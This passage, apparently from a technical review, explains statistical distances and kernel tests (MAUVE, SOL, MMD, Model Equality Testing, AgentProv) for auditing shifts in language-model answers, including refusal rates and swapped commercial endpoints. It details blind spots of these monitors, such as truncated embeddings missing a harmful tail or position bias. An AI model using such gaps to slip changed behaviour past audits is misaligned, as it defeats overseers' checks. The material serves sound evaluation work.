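If the model never gives two different texts the same state at the last token, the exact distance between two samples is zero only when the samples are identical. Two different samples of real text therefore have a positive distance. With the newer model Dream 7B in the first step, real web text scored 2.1 against other real web text, while text from an ordinary language model trained on the same collection scored 22.2.

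The researchers first tested SOL on a failure that other common scores miss. They split a collection of web texts into two sets of 3,000 and gradually replaced the texts in one set with copies of a single text, until all were identical. The variety of tokens within each text stayed nearly the same and generation perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, but SOL rose sharply. In another test, they replaced random tokens at the beginning of texts. SOL detected the change, but MAUVE with its usual embedding did not. Refusal or compliance often shows in the opening words of an answer, so this sensitivity could be useful for safety tests, although the researchers did not try any.

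They also reused the 2021 human ratings of eight GPT-2 systems. As in the longer MAUVE study, they report the rank correlation under the least favorable combination of random errors:

| Workers' question | MAUVE, GPT-2 Large | SOL, GPT-2 Large | MAUVE, Dream 7B | SOL, Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which text is more human-like? | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.952 |
| Which is more interesting? | 0.714 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
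| Which is more sensible? | 0.762 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.905 |

With eight systems, a rank correlation can change only in steps of about 0.024. With GPT-2 Large, SOL's lead is one step on two of the three questions and two steps on the third, which is weak evidence that SOL is the better measure. With Dream, the lead is larger on two questions and disappears on the other.

SOL takes little compute. For 5,000 texts, computing the states on a consumer graphics card takes 71 seconds with GPT-2 Large and 376 seconds with Dream, and the default slicing takes about one second.

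### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two texts are. If two models behave alike, an answer from one should be as similar to the other model's answers as to its own model's. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures the departure from this:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent answers from P, and y and y′ are independent answers from Q. In practice a tester averages the kernel over all pairs of sampled answers, usually leaving out each answer's comparison with itself.

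The simplest kernel for the running example is 1 if two answers fall in the same category and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.7² + 0.295² + 0.005² = 0.577. Two answers from model A match with probability 0.514, and one answer from each model with probability 0.456. The squared MMD is therefore 0.577 + 0.514 − 2 × 0.456, or 0.18 before rounding. With this kernel, the formula simplifies to the sum of the squared differences in probability:

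- **Model A:** 0.3² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.18
- **Model B:** 0² + 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002

Squaring makes small differences smaller, so model A's squared MMD is 900 times model B's, although its total variation is only 30 times as large. A tester could reverse the order by choosing a different kernel. If the kernel treats two answers as identical whenever both are harmful or both are harmless, model A's distance is zero and model B's is still 0.0002. With that kernel, the comparison is equivalent to a pass/fail test.

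*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives another definition of the MMD, which explains its name. The kernel sets a size limit on functions that assign a score to each answer, and the MMD is the largest difference between the two models' mean scores that any function within that limit can produce. For model A, the MMD is the square root of 0.18, about 0.42, and the function that produces it scores refusals high, safe help low and harmful answers at zero.

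Some kernels, called characteristic, give an MMD of zero only if the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel, which testers can apply to embeddings, is characteristic, according to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021). The similarity it assigns to two points falls from 1 toward 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is too small, each text is similar only to itself, and if it is too large, all texts look alike. A common default is the median distance between all pairs of texts.

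### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how large a distance chance alone can produce. The tester shuffles the answers between the two sources, keeping the group sizes the same, and recomputes the distance, as Chauvin and colleagues do with log probabilities. After perhaps 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original. This works because, if the sources are the same, the original grouping should look like any random one.

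The permutation test needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026), a study of locating changes in a data series, notes that the test controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size, provided that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution when nothing has changed. The paper also gives a fixed threshold that requires no shuffling. With the category kernel, 250 answers on each side and a 5% false-alarm rate, that threshold is an MMD of 0.50. Model A's true MMD is 0.42, so the fixed threshold would usually miss the drop in refusals from 70% to 40%, while a permutation test would detect it almost every time.

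Very small samples can make a significant result impossible. There are only 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three, and swapping the groups leaves the MMD unchanged, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 10%. With four answers in each group, the minimum is 2.9%. Testers who use many prompts avoid this limit by shuffling answers within each prompt and adding up the distances across prompts.

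### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues' test checks whether a paid service runs the model it advertises. It uses the MMD with a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token. "I can't help with that" and "I can't assist with that" match at four of five positions if each word is one token. "Sorry, I can't help with that" matches neither at any position, because the extra word shifts every other word by one place.

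This kernel can miss a complete change of meaning, because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "drink water" half the time and "avoid bleach" the other half, while another answers "drink bleach" or "avoid water" equally often. Both models have the same word frequencies at both positions, so the MMD is zero. Kernels that compare whole answers or all possible substrings can detect such a difference in principle, but in the researchers' tests these kernels needed more answers to detect most of the changes.

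In the main experiments, models continued 25 random snippets from Wikipedia in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The researchers collected an average of ten answers per snippet from the original model and ten from an altered version. Some altered versions were quantized, meaning that they stored the parameters at lower precision to save memory. Others carried a watermark, a slight statistical bias that makes a model's text recognizable. A test's power is the chance that it detects a difference that exists. The median power was 77.4%, but it varied enormously:

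| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | No change (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test did no better than chance for Gemma at 8 bits. This may be because compression hardly changed Gemma's answers or because the kernel is not sensitive to the change. In either case, passing the test does not prove that a model is unaltered.

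The test also had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning after 42 training steps on 1,000 examples. This held even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and prompted with Wikipedia text. Training a model for one purpose may therefore change how it answers unrelated prompts, including those in a safety test.

The researchers then audited 31 commercial Llama endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Besides the Wikipedia snippets, they used coding problems and general instructions for the smaller models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision model and a common half-precision version in at least half of ten repetitions. Eleven endpoints failed on at least one set of prompts, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's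 GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A large distance did not necessarily mean worse answers. On the coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Some pairs were far apart even though both almost always failed, because they failed in different ways. The researchers did not measure harm, which could be less closely linked to distance than accuracy was.

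### Missed changes and false differences

A later audit, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), found weaker results when it repeated the test with 8-bit versions of Llama models. On smaller models, the power was always below 20% and usually near the false-alarm rate of 5%. This is partly consistent with the original study, which reported power of 8% for Llama-3.1 8B but 79% for Llama-3 8B. The test also did much worse than its competitors on TinyChange, a benchmark of small alterations by Chauvin and colleagues.

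Cai and colleagues provide some evidence that the missed changes are subtle. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each of several models and their compressed versions, but the classifiers could not tell the versions apart and were only 49% to 52% accurate. The versions also scored within half a percentage point of each other on a general knowledge test. However, neither result rules out a change in rare harmful answers.

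Their other objection is that the test can find differences between two copies of the same model. They report that the distance can be large even for a reputable provider such as Together AI, which they attribute to differences in the software that runs the model. They give no figures and cite an audit by Gao and colleagues, but Together AI passed every test in it. The paper on the audit discloses that one of those researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The general point is still plausible, because when Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers with greedy decoding, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model.

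Whether such an alarm is false depends on the purpose of the test. If different software changes the probabilities of a model's answers, the two distributions do differ, and the alarm is wrong only if it is taken as evidence that the provider swapped the model. A safety tester would want to know whether the difference is large enough to matter. A test of exact equality does not show this, because with enough answers it will detect any difference its kernel can register, however small.

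*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a tolerance setting, so that the test raises an alarm only for changes above a chosen size. The test is also sequential, meaning that it evaluates the evidence as answers arrive and can stop early, while still limiting the overall rate of false alarms. In trials on toxicity and translation quality, it detected changes using hundreds of prompts. A developer who expects an update to alter a model's style could track toxicity scores this way without getting an alarm for every difference in wording.

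### Testing the effect of a changed prompt

The same statistics can compare one model's answers to two prompts. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method for this called distribution-based perturbation analysis. A tester samples k answers to the original prompt and k to a changed one, embeds them all and computes two sets of cosine similarities, which measure how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. One set contains all pairs of original answers, and the other contains all pairs of one original and one new answer. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets. A permutation test that shuffles the answers gives the p-value. Shuffling the similarities instead would be invalid because each answer contributes to many of them.

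In their first case study, the researchers asked nine models a medical question, with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to make no difference and four other roles, such as comedian and child, to change the answers. The table shows how many roles had a significant effect at the 5% level:

| Model | Medical roles (of 4) | Other roles (of 4) |
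|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 |
| SmolLM-135M | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |

Chance alone would produce about four significant results in 72 tests, but there were 18, so some of the effects are real. Rauba and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust than smaller ones. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, since it matched their expectations as well as GPT-3.5 did. It is debatable whether a model should answer a doctor-like prompt exactly as it answers a plain one.

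A second case study has a clearer standard, which is that a good model changes its answers only when a relevant detail changes. The researchers asked models for recommendations about patients' risk of heart disease and changed either an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name, or a relevant one, such as the cholesterol level. Phi-3 detected the largest number of relevant changes at an allowed false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B detected the largest number at 5%.

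The statistic can miss changes because, unlike the MMD, it leaves out how similar the new answers are to each other. Suppose that a model refuses half the time and helps half the time, and that after a change to the prompt it always helps. If two answers count as similar when they are of the same kind, half of the pairs of original answers are similar, and so are half of the mixed pairs, which combine an original answer with a new one. Because these proportions are equal, the test finds no change, although the model has stopped refusing. The squared MMD would be 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Running the test again with the two prompts swapped would reveal the change, because all pairs of new answers are similar but only half of the mixed pairs are. The researchers describe their paper as conceptual and call for stronger empirical tests.

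### Comparing tool choices instead of texts

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by the tools they choose when acting as agents. Each of its 20 test situations contains a neutral request and several tools that could do the job equally well, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email. The researchers sample 50 answers per situation and record only which tool the model called, with separate categories for no call and a malformed call. They shuffle the order of the tools each time so that a preference for the first option does not affect the results.

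The kernel is 1 if two answers come from the same situation and choose the same tool, and 0 otherwise. This is the category kernel from the running example, so the squared MMD again reduces to a sum of squared differences between shares. The permutation test shuffles answers within each situation. An audit takes 1,000 requests and typically costs less than a dollar.

The test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when the researchers compared each model with itself. Model Equality Testing did equally well. A third method, the rank-based uniformity test, also told apart all 630 pairs but raised two false alarms. This method takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the reference model. *DiFR* (2025) explains that it scores the service's answer by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens. If the models are the same, the service's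 answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the reference answers.

The methods differed when Wang and colleagues added a system prompt, an instruction that a provider places before the user's message. They tested five models with a single space, a short standard sentence and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The models themselves were unchanged, so the researchers counted every alarm as false:

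| Test | False alarms in 15 comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProv | 1 | 7% |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 8 | 53% |
| Model Equality Testing | 10 | 67% |

A single space was enough to trigger Model Equality Testing for three of the five models. Fifteen comparisons are too few for precise rates, and the 95% confidence interval for AgentProv's 7% runs from 0.2% to 32%, but the contrast with Model Equality Testing is clear. The problem is also common in practice. The researchers checked 75 endpoints through OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, some of them with hidden instructions.

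Results on live services are harder to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows which model a commercial endpoint runs. Of nine endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven as genuine, the rank-based test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Five of the nine had extra tokens that suggest a hidden prompt, and AgentProv accepted four of those five. These results are consistent with the text-based tests reacting to hidden prompts rather than to different models, but they don't prove it.

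For safety, insensitivity to system prompts can be a disadvantage. A hidden instruction may make a model refuse less often or answer more carelessly, which affects users even if the provider hasn't swapped the model. A safety tester could keep AgentProv's design but replace the tools with three categories of answer, namely refusal, safe help and harmful answer. The test would then detect model A's shift easily, but with 50 answers on each side it would probably miss model B's. Two samples of that size from the same reference model would have an average squared distance of 0.017 by chance, about 85 times model B's true squared distance of 0.0002.

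## How the choice of embedding changes the result

MAUVE, SOL and most kernel tests for text first turn each answer into an embedding, and every later step uses only that embedding. If two answers have the same embedding, no distance computed from the embeddings can distinguish them. Such exact matches are rare, and *SOL* cites a proof that a transformer's last-token state almost surely differs between any two different texts. The usual problem is that a dangerous difference between answers changes the embedding much less than a harmless one does.

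For example, suppose a reference model advises "Take 2 tablets every 8 hours". One altered model always says 9 tablets instead of 2, and another gives the correct dose in a chattier style. Suppose also that changing the digit moves the embedding by 0.1 and changing the style moves it by 1. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the squared MMD from the reference is 0.010 for the model that recommends an overdose and 0.787 for the chatty one. A model that used the chatty style in only 12% of its answers would be further from the reference, at 0.011, than the model that always recommends an overdose.

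Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured a similar case. They took correct answers to questions about a source text and changed one fact in each. They report each distance in standard deviations above the noise floor, which is the average distance between two samples from the same source:

| Embedding | Wrong number | Wrong entity | Flipped negation | Correct rewrite |
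|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average over tokens | 10.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| GPT-2 Large, state at the last token | 4.9 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted with source and answer | 258.7 | 112.0 | 380.5 | −0.4 |

The two older models responded to a wrong number, but the conditions were favorable because every answer in the altered set was wrong and the style stayed the same. Squared MMD grows with the square of the share of altered answers, so if only one answer in ten had a wrong number, the expected response would be about a hundredth as large, or 0.1 for BERT and 2.6 for Qwen.

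### Edits that clusters register and edits they ignore

Pimentel and colleagues tested which edits affect the clusters that MAUVE uses. They kept 2,500 human-written web articles as the reference, edited another 2,500, and clustered the texts by GPT-2 XL's hidden state at the last token.

Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect on the cluster-based divergences. Text without these articles was closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's output was by all of these measures. Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect. However, removing all stopwords (common words such as "that" and "so") or shuffling all the words within each text made the texts look completely different from the reference.

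The researchers also swapped the first halves of articles with one another. This raised the divergence, and only the mismatch within each article could have done so, because the collection still contained the same openings and endings. The clusters therefore reflect coherence to some extent. They contain little information about surface features, and explained only about 20% of the variation in the share of a text made up of stopwords or punctuation.

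Ignoring small function words may be sensible when comparing writing quality, because current models rarely get articles wrong. It is riskier when evaluating safety, because a missing "not" is as small an edit as a missing "the" but can reverse a warning. In Liu and colleagues' test, BERT responded less to a flipped negation than to either of the other errors.

The texts used to form the clusters also affect what the clusters separate. In experiments by Pimentel and colleagues, clusters formed from general web text predicted whether a review was positive or negative. Clusters predicted a text's author or topic reasonably well only when they were formed from texts that differed in author or topic. So if harmful answers are a small part of the pool, k-means may mix them with safe ones, as in the earlier lock example.

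### The position of a change within the text

In 2023 stress tests, Tianxing He and colleagues found that MAUVE failed to detect damage at the beginning or in the middle of a text when it used its usual embedding, GPT-2's state at the last token. *SOL* reproduced this and measured the same bias without clusters, by altering ten tokens in texts of up to 256 tokens and computing the sliced Wasserstein distance between last-token embeddings. The distance for undamaged text was 0.97.

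| Edit | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens replaced at random | 2.55 | 3.75 | 23.92 |
| Ten tokens shuffled | 3.50 | 2.65 | 23.56 |

Replacing tokens at the end of the text had 14.5 times the effect on the distance of replacing them at the beginning, after subtracting the value for undamaged text. This distance does not use MAUVE's clustering, so the clustering cannot be the cause.

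The last few tokens can also decide a comparison between real models. Two sizes of a text generator called ELF differed by 0.168 in MAUVE score. When the researchers cut the last eight tokens from every text, including the human ones, the gap shrank to 0.024. The cut mainly changed how the texts ended. The share of the larger model's texts that ended with a period fell from 54% to 3%. Chat models often close with a stock offer of further help, so an update that changed only that line could produce a large distance.

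Averaging the states of all tokens, known as mean pooling, removes the bias toward the end but can make the score too sensitive to light damage. The table shows MAUVE scores for human text into which the researchers inserted a meaningless marker at random places:

| Markers per 100 words | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
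| 10 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With averaged embeddings, the score is close to its minimum at 10 markers per 100 words, so it can hardly distinguish lightly damaged text from ruined text.

Averaging can also hide a change. Liu and colleagues inserted one off-topic sentence at the beginning, middle or end of a passage and compared the effect with that of a harmless paraphrase. With the last-token state of a Qwen model, the effect was 16.4 times as large at the end as at the beginning. With averaged states, the position made no difference, but the off-topic sentence had hardly more effect than the paraphrase in any position.

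SOL keeps the states of all tokens, but with GPT-2 its bias is the opposite of MAUVE's. Each GPT-2 state depends only on the text up to that point, so an early change affects nearly all the states, while a late change affects few. Shuffling a fifth of the tokens in the first 5% of each text raised SOL from 0.224 to 0.340, but the same edit in the last 5% raised it only to 0.226. With Dream 7B, which reads text in both directions, the two edits had similar effects. A tester using GPT-2 embeddings could therefore miss a short, dangerous addition at the end of a long answer if they measure with SOL, or a changed opening if they measure with MAUVE.

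### Truncated texts and weak embedding models

Many embedding models read only the beginning of a text. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in research on synthetic copies of private documents, where MAUVE is a standard measure of quality. Of five embedding models that an earlier study used, one reads only the first 75 tokens by default, one the first 128 and three the first 256. The clinical notes in the paper's own data average about 450 tokens, so even the 256-token limit leaves out roughly 40% of an average note.

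Truncation can give different answers exactly the same embedding. If a model gives 300 tokens of general safety advice and then explains how to make a poison, an embedding model that cuts off its input after 256 tokens will give that answer the same embedding as one that stops after the same advice.

Hu and colleagues also scored one synthetic dataset with several embedding models. Two weaker models, including the popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2, gave higher MAUVE scores than the stronger Qwen3-Embedding-4B. The researchers call the higher scores inflated. That is plausible, because a model that represents two kinds of text almost identically will make their distributions look alike, but nobody knows the correct score. For their own evaluation, they chose embedding models trained on scientific abstracts and medical articles, with a limit of 512 tokens. MAUVE scores from studies that use different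 embedding models are not comparable.

Newer embedding models can be less sensitive to changes in text than older ones. When *SOL* shuffled 1% of the words in each text, the squared distance rose by 46% with GPT-2 Large but by only 2% to 6% with three modern text encoders (GTE, E5 and BGE). Developers build such encoders largely for search, where two versions of a text with the same meaning should have similar embeddings. With another encoder, NeoBERT, the distance fell by 6% when *SOL* raised the number of inserted markers from 20 to 50 per 100 words.

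### Separating the embedding from the distance

MAUVE and an MMD test usually differ in both embedding and distance, so comparing their results does not show which of these two choices matters. Liu and colleagues varied the two separately while developing a measure called CHORD. CHORD places each text in a prompt that asks a language model, by default Qwen3.5-27B, to sum up the text's coherence in one word. The embedding is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, taken from the third-to-last layer without generating the word. The distance is the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel.

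To test it, the researchers damaged 500 human-written passages in nine ways. Another model introduced contradictions, reversed causes and effects, broke transitions or changed the topic in up to three sentences per passage. Simple rules shuffled words, reordered or repeated sentences, or mixed in sentences from elsewhere. As a control, a model paraphrased up to three sentences without changing their meaning. A measure detects a kind of damage only if it responds more strongly to the damage than to the paraphrase, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. Here are some of the responses, again in standard deviations above the noise floor:

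| Measure | Reversed cause | Contradiction | Sentences from other documents | Harmless paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE's clusters, GPT-2 Large | 23.1 | 27.6 | 44.9 | 27.3 |
| MMD, MiniLM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.5 | −0.3 |
| CHORD, Qwen3.5-27B | 25.6 | 84.3 | 1,082 | 6.0 |

The paraphrase in the last column had almost the same effect on MAUVE as the contradictions did, so the clusters reflected the rewriting itself. Without that comparison, MAUVE's 27.6 would look like a clear detection of contradictions.

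The researchers then combined four embeddings with four distances. GPT-2 embeddings with MMD detected three of the nine kinds of damage, while the Qwen embeddings detected all nine even with MAUVE's clusters. Across all 16 combinations, changing the embedding affected the results much more than changing the distance. The choice of distance mainly affected how many texts the test needed. This agrees with the earlier finding that different divergences rank GPT-2 systems almost identically. But the edits affected almost every passage in a damaged set, so the choice of distance may still matter when only a few answers are harmful.

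A prompt helps only if the model can follow it. Qwen3.5-27B detected 38 of 40 combinations of damage type and severity with the coherence prompt, and 26 with averaged states and no prompt. GPT-2 XL detected 2 with the prompt and 18 with averaging. With the prompt, GPT-2 XL responded reliably more strongly to the harmless paraphrase than to the damage in 27 of the 40 cases.

The choice of embedding can reverse the sign of a measure's correlation with human ratings. Liu and colleagues reused the ratings from the original MAUVE study and scored the texts that the crowd workers had read, about 600 per system. MAUVE's rank correlation with the "human-like" ratings was −0.21 with GPT-2 embeddings and 0.90 with embeddings from ELECTRA, another language model. The embedding is not the only factor, though, because *SOL* reports a correlation of at least 0.88 for MAUVE with GPT-2 Large on freshly generated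 texts of the same length.

### Alternatives to general embeddings

Word counts and other string features don't require an embedding model, but they also miss some differences between texts. Reordering a text's sentences leaves its word counts unchanged, so no distance between word counts can detect the change. Pillutla and colleagues found that features based on shared strings failed to reproduce expected trends in text quality, whereas most language-model embeddings succeeded. Even GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, produced useful comparisons. Comparing exact strings does detect a changed digit, but it also treats every harmless rewording as a difference.

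A judge can assess the relevant property directly. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B, the model behind CHORD, rate the coherence of each passage from 0 to 10, then compared the average rating of each damaged set with that of a separate set of undamaged human texts. This comparison detected all nine kinds of damage. The judge's response to contradictions was 16.2 and CHORD's was 84.3, and the researchers count the larger response as an advantage of CHORD. But the judge also responded less to the harmless paraphrase, at 0.3 compared with CHORD's 6.0. A tester can also read the passages that the judge rated low.

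The same researchers also tried an embedding aimed at safety, by changing CHORD's prompt to ask whether a text is harmful, unsafe or toxic. They started with 1,000 safe answers from a chat model and replaced some of them with unsafe ones. In a control set they used safe answers to the same prompts as replacements. The table shows how much more each measure responded to the unsafe replacements than to the safe ones:

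| Measure | 1% unsafe | 5% unsafe | 10% unsafe | 50% unsafe | Lowest share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD, safety prompt | 0.09 | 2.27 | 10.23 | 238.38 | 5% |
| CHORD, neutral prompt | 0.00 | 1.63 | 5.64 | 122.47 | 5% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 0.31 | 2.26 | 5.15 | 28.28 | 10% |
| MAUVE, GPT-2 Large | −0.19 | −0.14 | −0.79 | −1.97 | None |

MAUVE did not detect the change even when half of the answers were unsafe. CHORD detected it at 5% with either prompt, so naming the harm in the prompt was not essential, though doing so roughly doubled CHORD's response at the highest unsafe share. No measure detected unsafe shares of 1% or 2%, the range that includes model B's 1.5% in the running example. A perfect judge would have found ten unsafe answers in the 1% set and none in the control, but Granite Guardian, which has 2 billion parameters, is evidently far from perfect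 on this data.

A much simpler feature can detect some harms. For the dosage example, a tester could write a program that extracts the number of tablets and the interval from each answer, and then compare the distributions of daily doses. This would reveal the changed digit whatever the style of the answer. Such a feature detects only the harm it was built for, so it works best alongside a general embedding.

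### Checking an embedding with planted changes

Before relying on a distance, a tester can plant a known harmful change and check whether the distance responds. The following procedure adapts the design of Liu and colleagues to safety:

1. Collect answers from the reference model and measure the distance between many pairs of separate samples. This gives the noise floor and its spread.
2. Make harmful versions of some answers. Depending on the harm of interest, change a digit in a dose, delete a warning, or replace a refusal with instructions. Plant the changes at several rates, such as 1%, 5% and 25%, and at the beginning, middle and end of the answers, including beyond the point where the embedding model stops reading.
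3. Make harmless versions of the same answers with the same amount of editing. This control is essential because, with enough texts, a paraphrase alone will also exceed the noise floor.
4. Read a sample of the edited answers. An editing model sometimes returns a sentence unchanged or fails to create the intended error.
5. Resample the original answers many times, using the same selection for the harmful and harmless versions, and compute the difference between the two responses each time. The distance passes at a given rate if the 95% confidence interval for that difference lies above zero.
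6. Repeat the test with embedding models from different families and with different kinds of pooling.

Using a second editing model also helps, because an embedding may respond to the first one's style. Liu and colleagues edited their passages with a Qwen model, from the same family as CHORD's default embedding model. When they repeated the edits with a Mistral model, CHORD detected 11 of the 12 combinations of model-written damage and severity, compared with 10 for the Qwen edits.

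Trying several embedding models takes little computing time. On one data-center GPU, embedding 500 texts of 512 tokens took 46.5 seconds with Qwen3.5-27B and about 2 seconds with GPT-2 Large. If one embedding detects a planted overdose and another does not, a small distance under the second embedding is not evidence that two models give equally safe doses.

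## How many samples a comparison needs

Even with a suitable embedding, the distance between two samples of answers is an estimate of the distance between two models. Bias is the average error of that estimate over many repetitions of the test, and variance is how much the estimate changes from one repetition to the next. Both affect the test's power to detect a real difference of a given size. Larger samples reduce the variance and usually the bias, but the number of answers needed depends on the measure and the size of the difference.

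### The noise floor

Most distances cannot be negative, so chance differences between two samples from the same model create a noise floor above zero. For the running example, the table shows the average total variation that a tester would measure from the shares of refusals, safe help and harmful answers:

| Answers from each model | Reference against itself | Reference against model B | Reference against model A |
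|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.058 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.30 |
| True value | 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

With 100 answers, model B's average measured distance is almost six times its true distance, and nearly all of it is noise. Someone who saw only the value 0.058 could not tell this. Model A's shift is far above the noise floor at every sample size.

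Some estimators have no such bias. The usual estimate of the squared MMD, which leaves out each answer's comparison with itself, averages zero for two samples from one model and is sometimes negative. Individual estimates still vary around zero, so a tester needs to know the spread as well as the average. Gao and colleagues describe finding the spread either by drawing many pairs of samples from the reference model, which takes extra answers, or by using a permutation test, which may have less power.

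A noise floor applies only to the setup in which the tester measured it. Between two sets of undamaged web texts, *SOL* measured distances of 0.224 with GPT-2 Large, 0.870 with OLMo-2-1B, 0.914 with Qwen3-0.6B and 2.493 with Dream 7B. A distance of 1 would be more than four times the floor with GPT-2 Large but less than half the floor with Dream 7B.

Pass/fail tests have the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends comparing two samples from one model before comparing two models. It cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which results from the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

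### Two opposed errors in MAUVE

*Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (Liu, Pillutla and colleagues, 2021) explains why MAUVE's bias can go in either direction. Coarse clusters make two distributions look closer than they are, as in the lock example. With too few texts, some clusters by chance contain no texts from one of the distributions, which makes the two look further apart than they are. Using more clusters reduces the first error but increases the second.

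Liu and colleagues prove a bound for a relative of MAUVE called the frontier integral. It averages the two KL divergences along MAUVE's curve instead of taking the area under it, and lies between 0 (equal distributions) and 1. With n independent texts from each side and k clusters, the expected error is at most

C [(√(k/n) + k/n) ln n + 1/k],

where C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The first part is the sampling error, which depends on the number of clusters per text. The second part, 1/k, is the error from clustering. Leaving out the logarithm and the smaller term k/n, the two errors balance when √(k/n) = 1/k, or k = n^(1/3). For 5,000 texts this suggests on the order of 17 clusters, whereas MAUVE's default is 500.

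The default may still be sound, because the 1/k term holds for an ideal grouping rather than for k-means, and the sampling term covers the worst case. If most texts fall into a few clusters, the sampling error grows much more slowly with k, and Pillutla and colleagues use this to justify large values of k. When there are many clusters relative to texts, they also suggest adding half a text to every cluster's count so that no count is zero.

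Sampling error also explains why MAUVE gives two samples from the same source a score below 1. With k clusters and n texts in each sample, chance differences in the cluster shares make KL(P ‖ R) about (1 − λ)² k/n and KL(Q ‖ R) about λ² k/n. For 500 clusters and 5,000 texts per sample, k/n is 0.1 and the score, which is the area under the curve, is 0.97. *SOL* measured the same value for two sets of human-written web texts.

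### MAUVE scores at different sample sizes

Pillutla and colleagues report that MAUVE scores usually fall as the sample grows, so small samples make a model look better. This seems to contradict the theory that small samples make distributions look further apart. It probably happens because testers usually set the number of clusters to a tenth of the number of texts. Larger samples are therefore divided into finer clusters, which capture more of the real difference, while the sampling error stays about the same because the ratio of clusters to texts is fixed.

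Measurements in *SOL* fit this explanation. *SOL* compared 25,000 human-written texts with 25,000 from a diffusion language model, which refines many words at once instead of writing from left to right, and computed MAUVE on subsets of 500 to 25,000 texts. With a tenth as many clusters as texts, the score fell as the sample grew and had not settled at 5,000 texts. With a fixed number of clusters, the score for two sets of human texts rose toward 1.

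Two MAUVE scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same embedding, number of texts and number of clusters. Pillutla and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 texts from each source and reporting the standard deviation over several runs. They suggest more texts or more runs for subtle differences.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, used 1,024 texts from every model they compared. They point out that equal sample sizes also matter for a common measure of diversity, the entropy of the tokens at each position across texts. With 1,024 texts, that entropy cannot exceed ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, however varied the model's output is. A comparison with equal sample sizes still needs a noise floor. Franca and Tong's main table lists MMDs of 0.047, 0.049 and 0.050 for three models but 0.000 for the reference text, so readers cannot tell from it whether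 such small differences between models exceed chance.

### How quickly the noise floor falls

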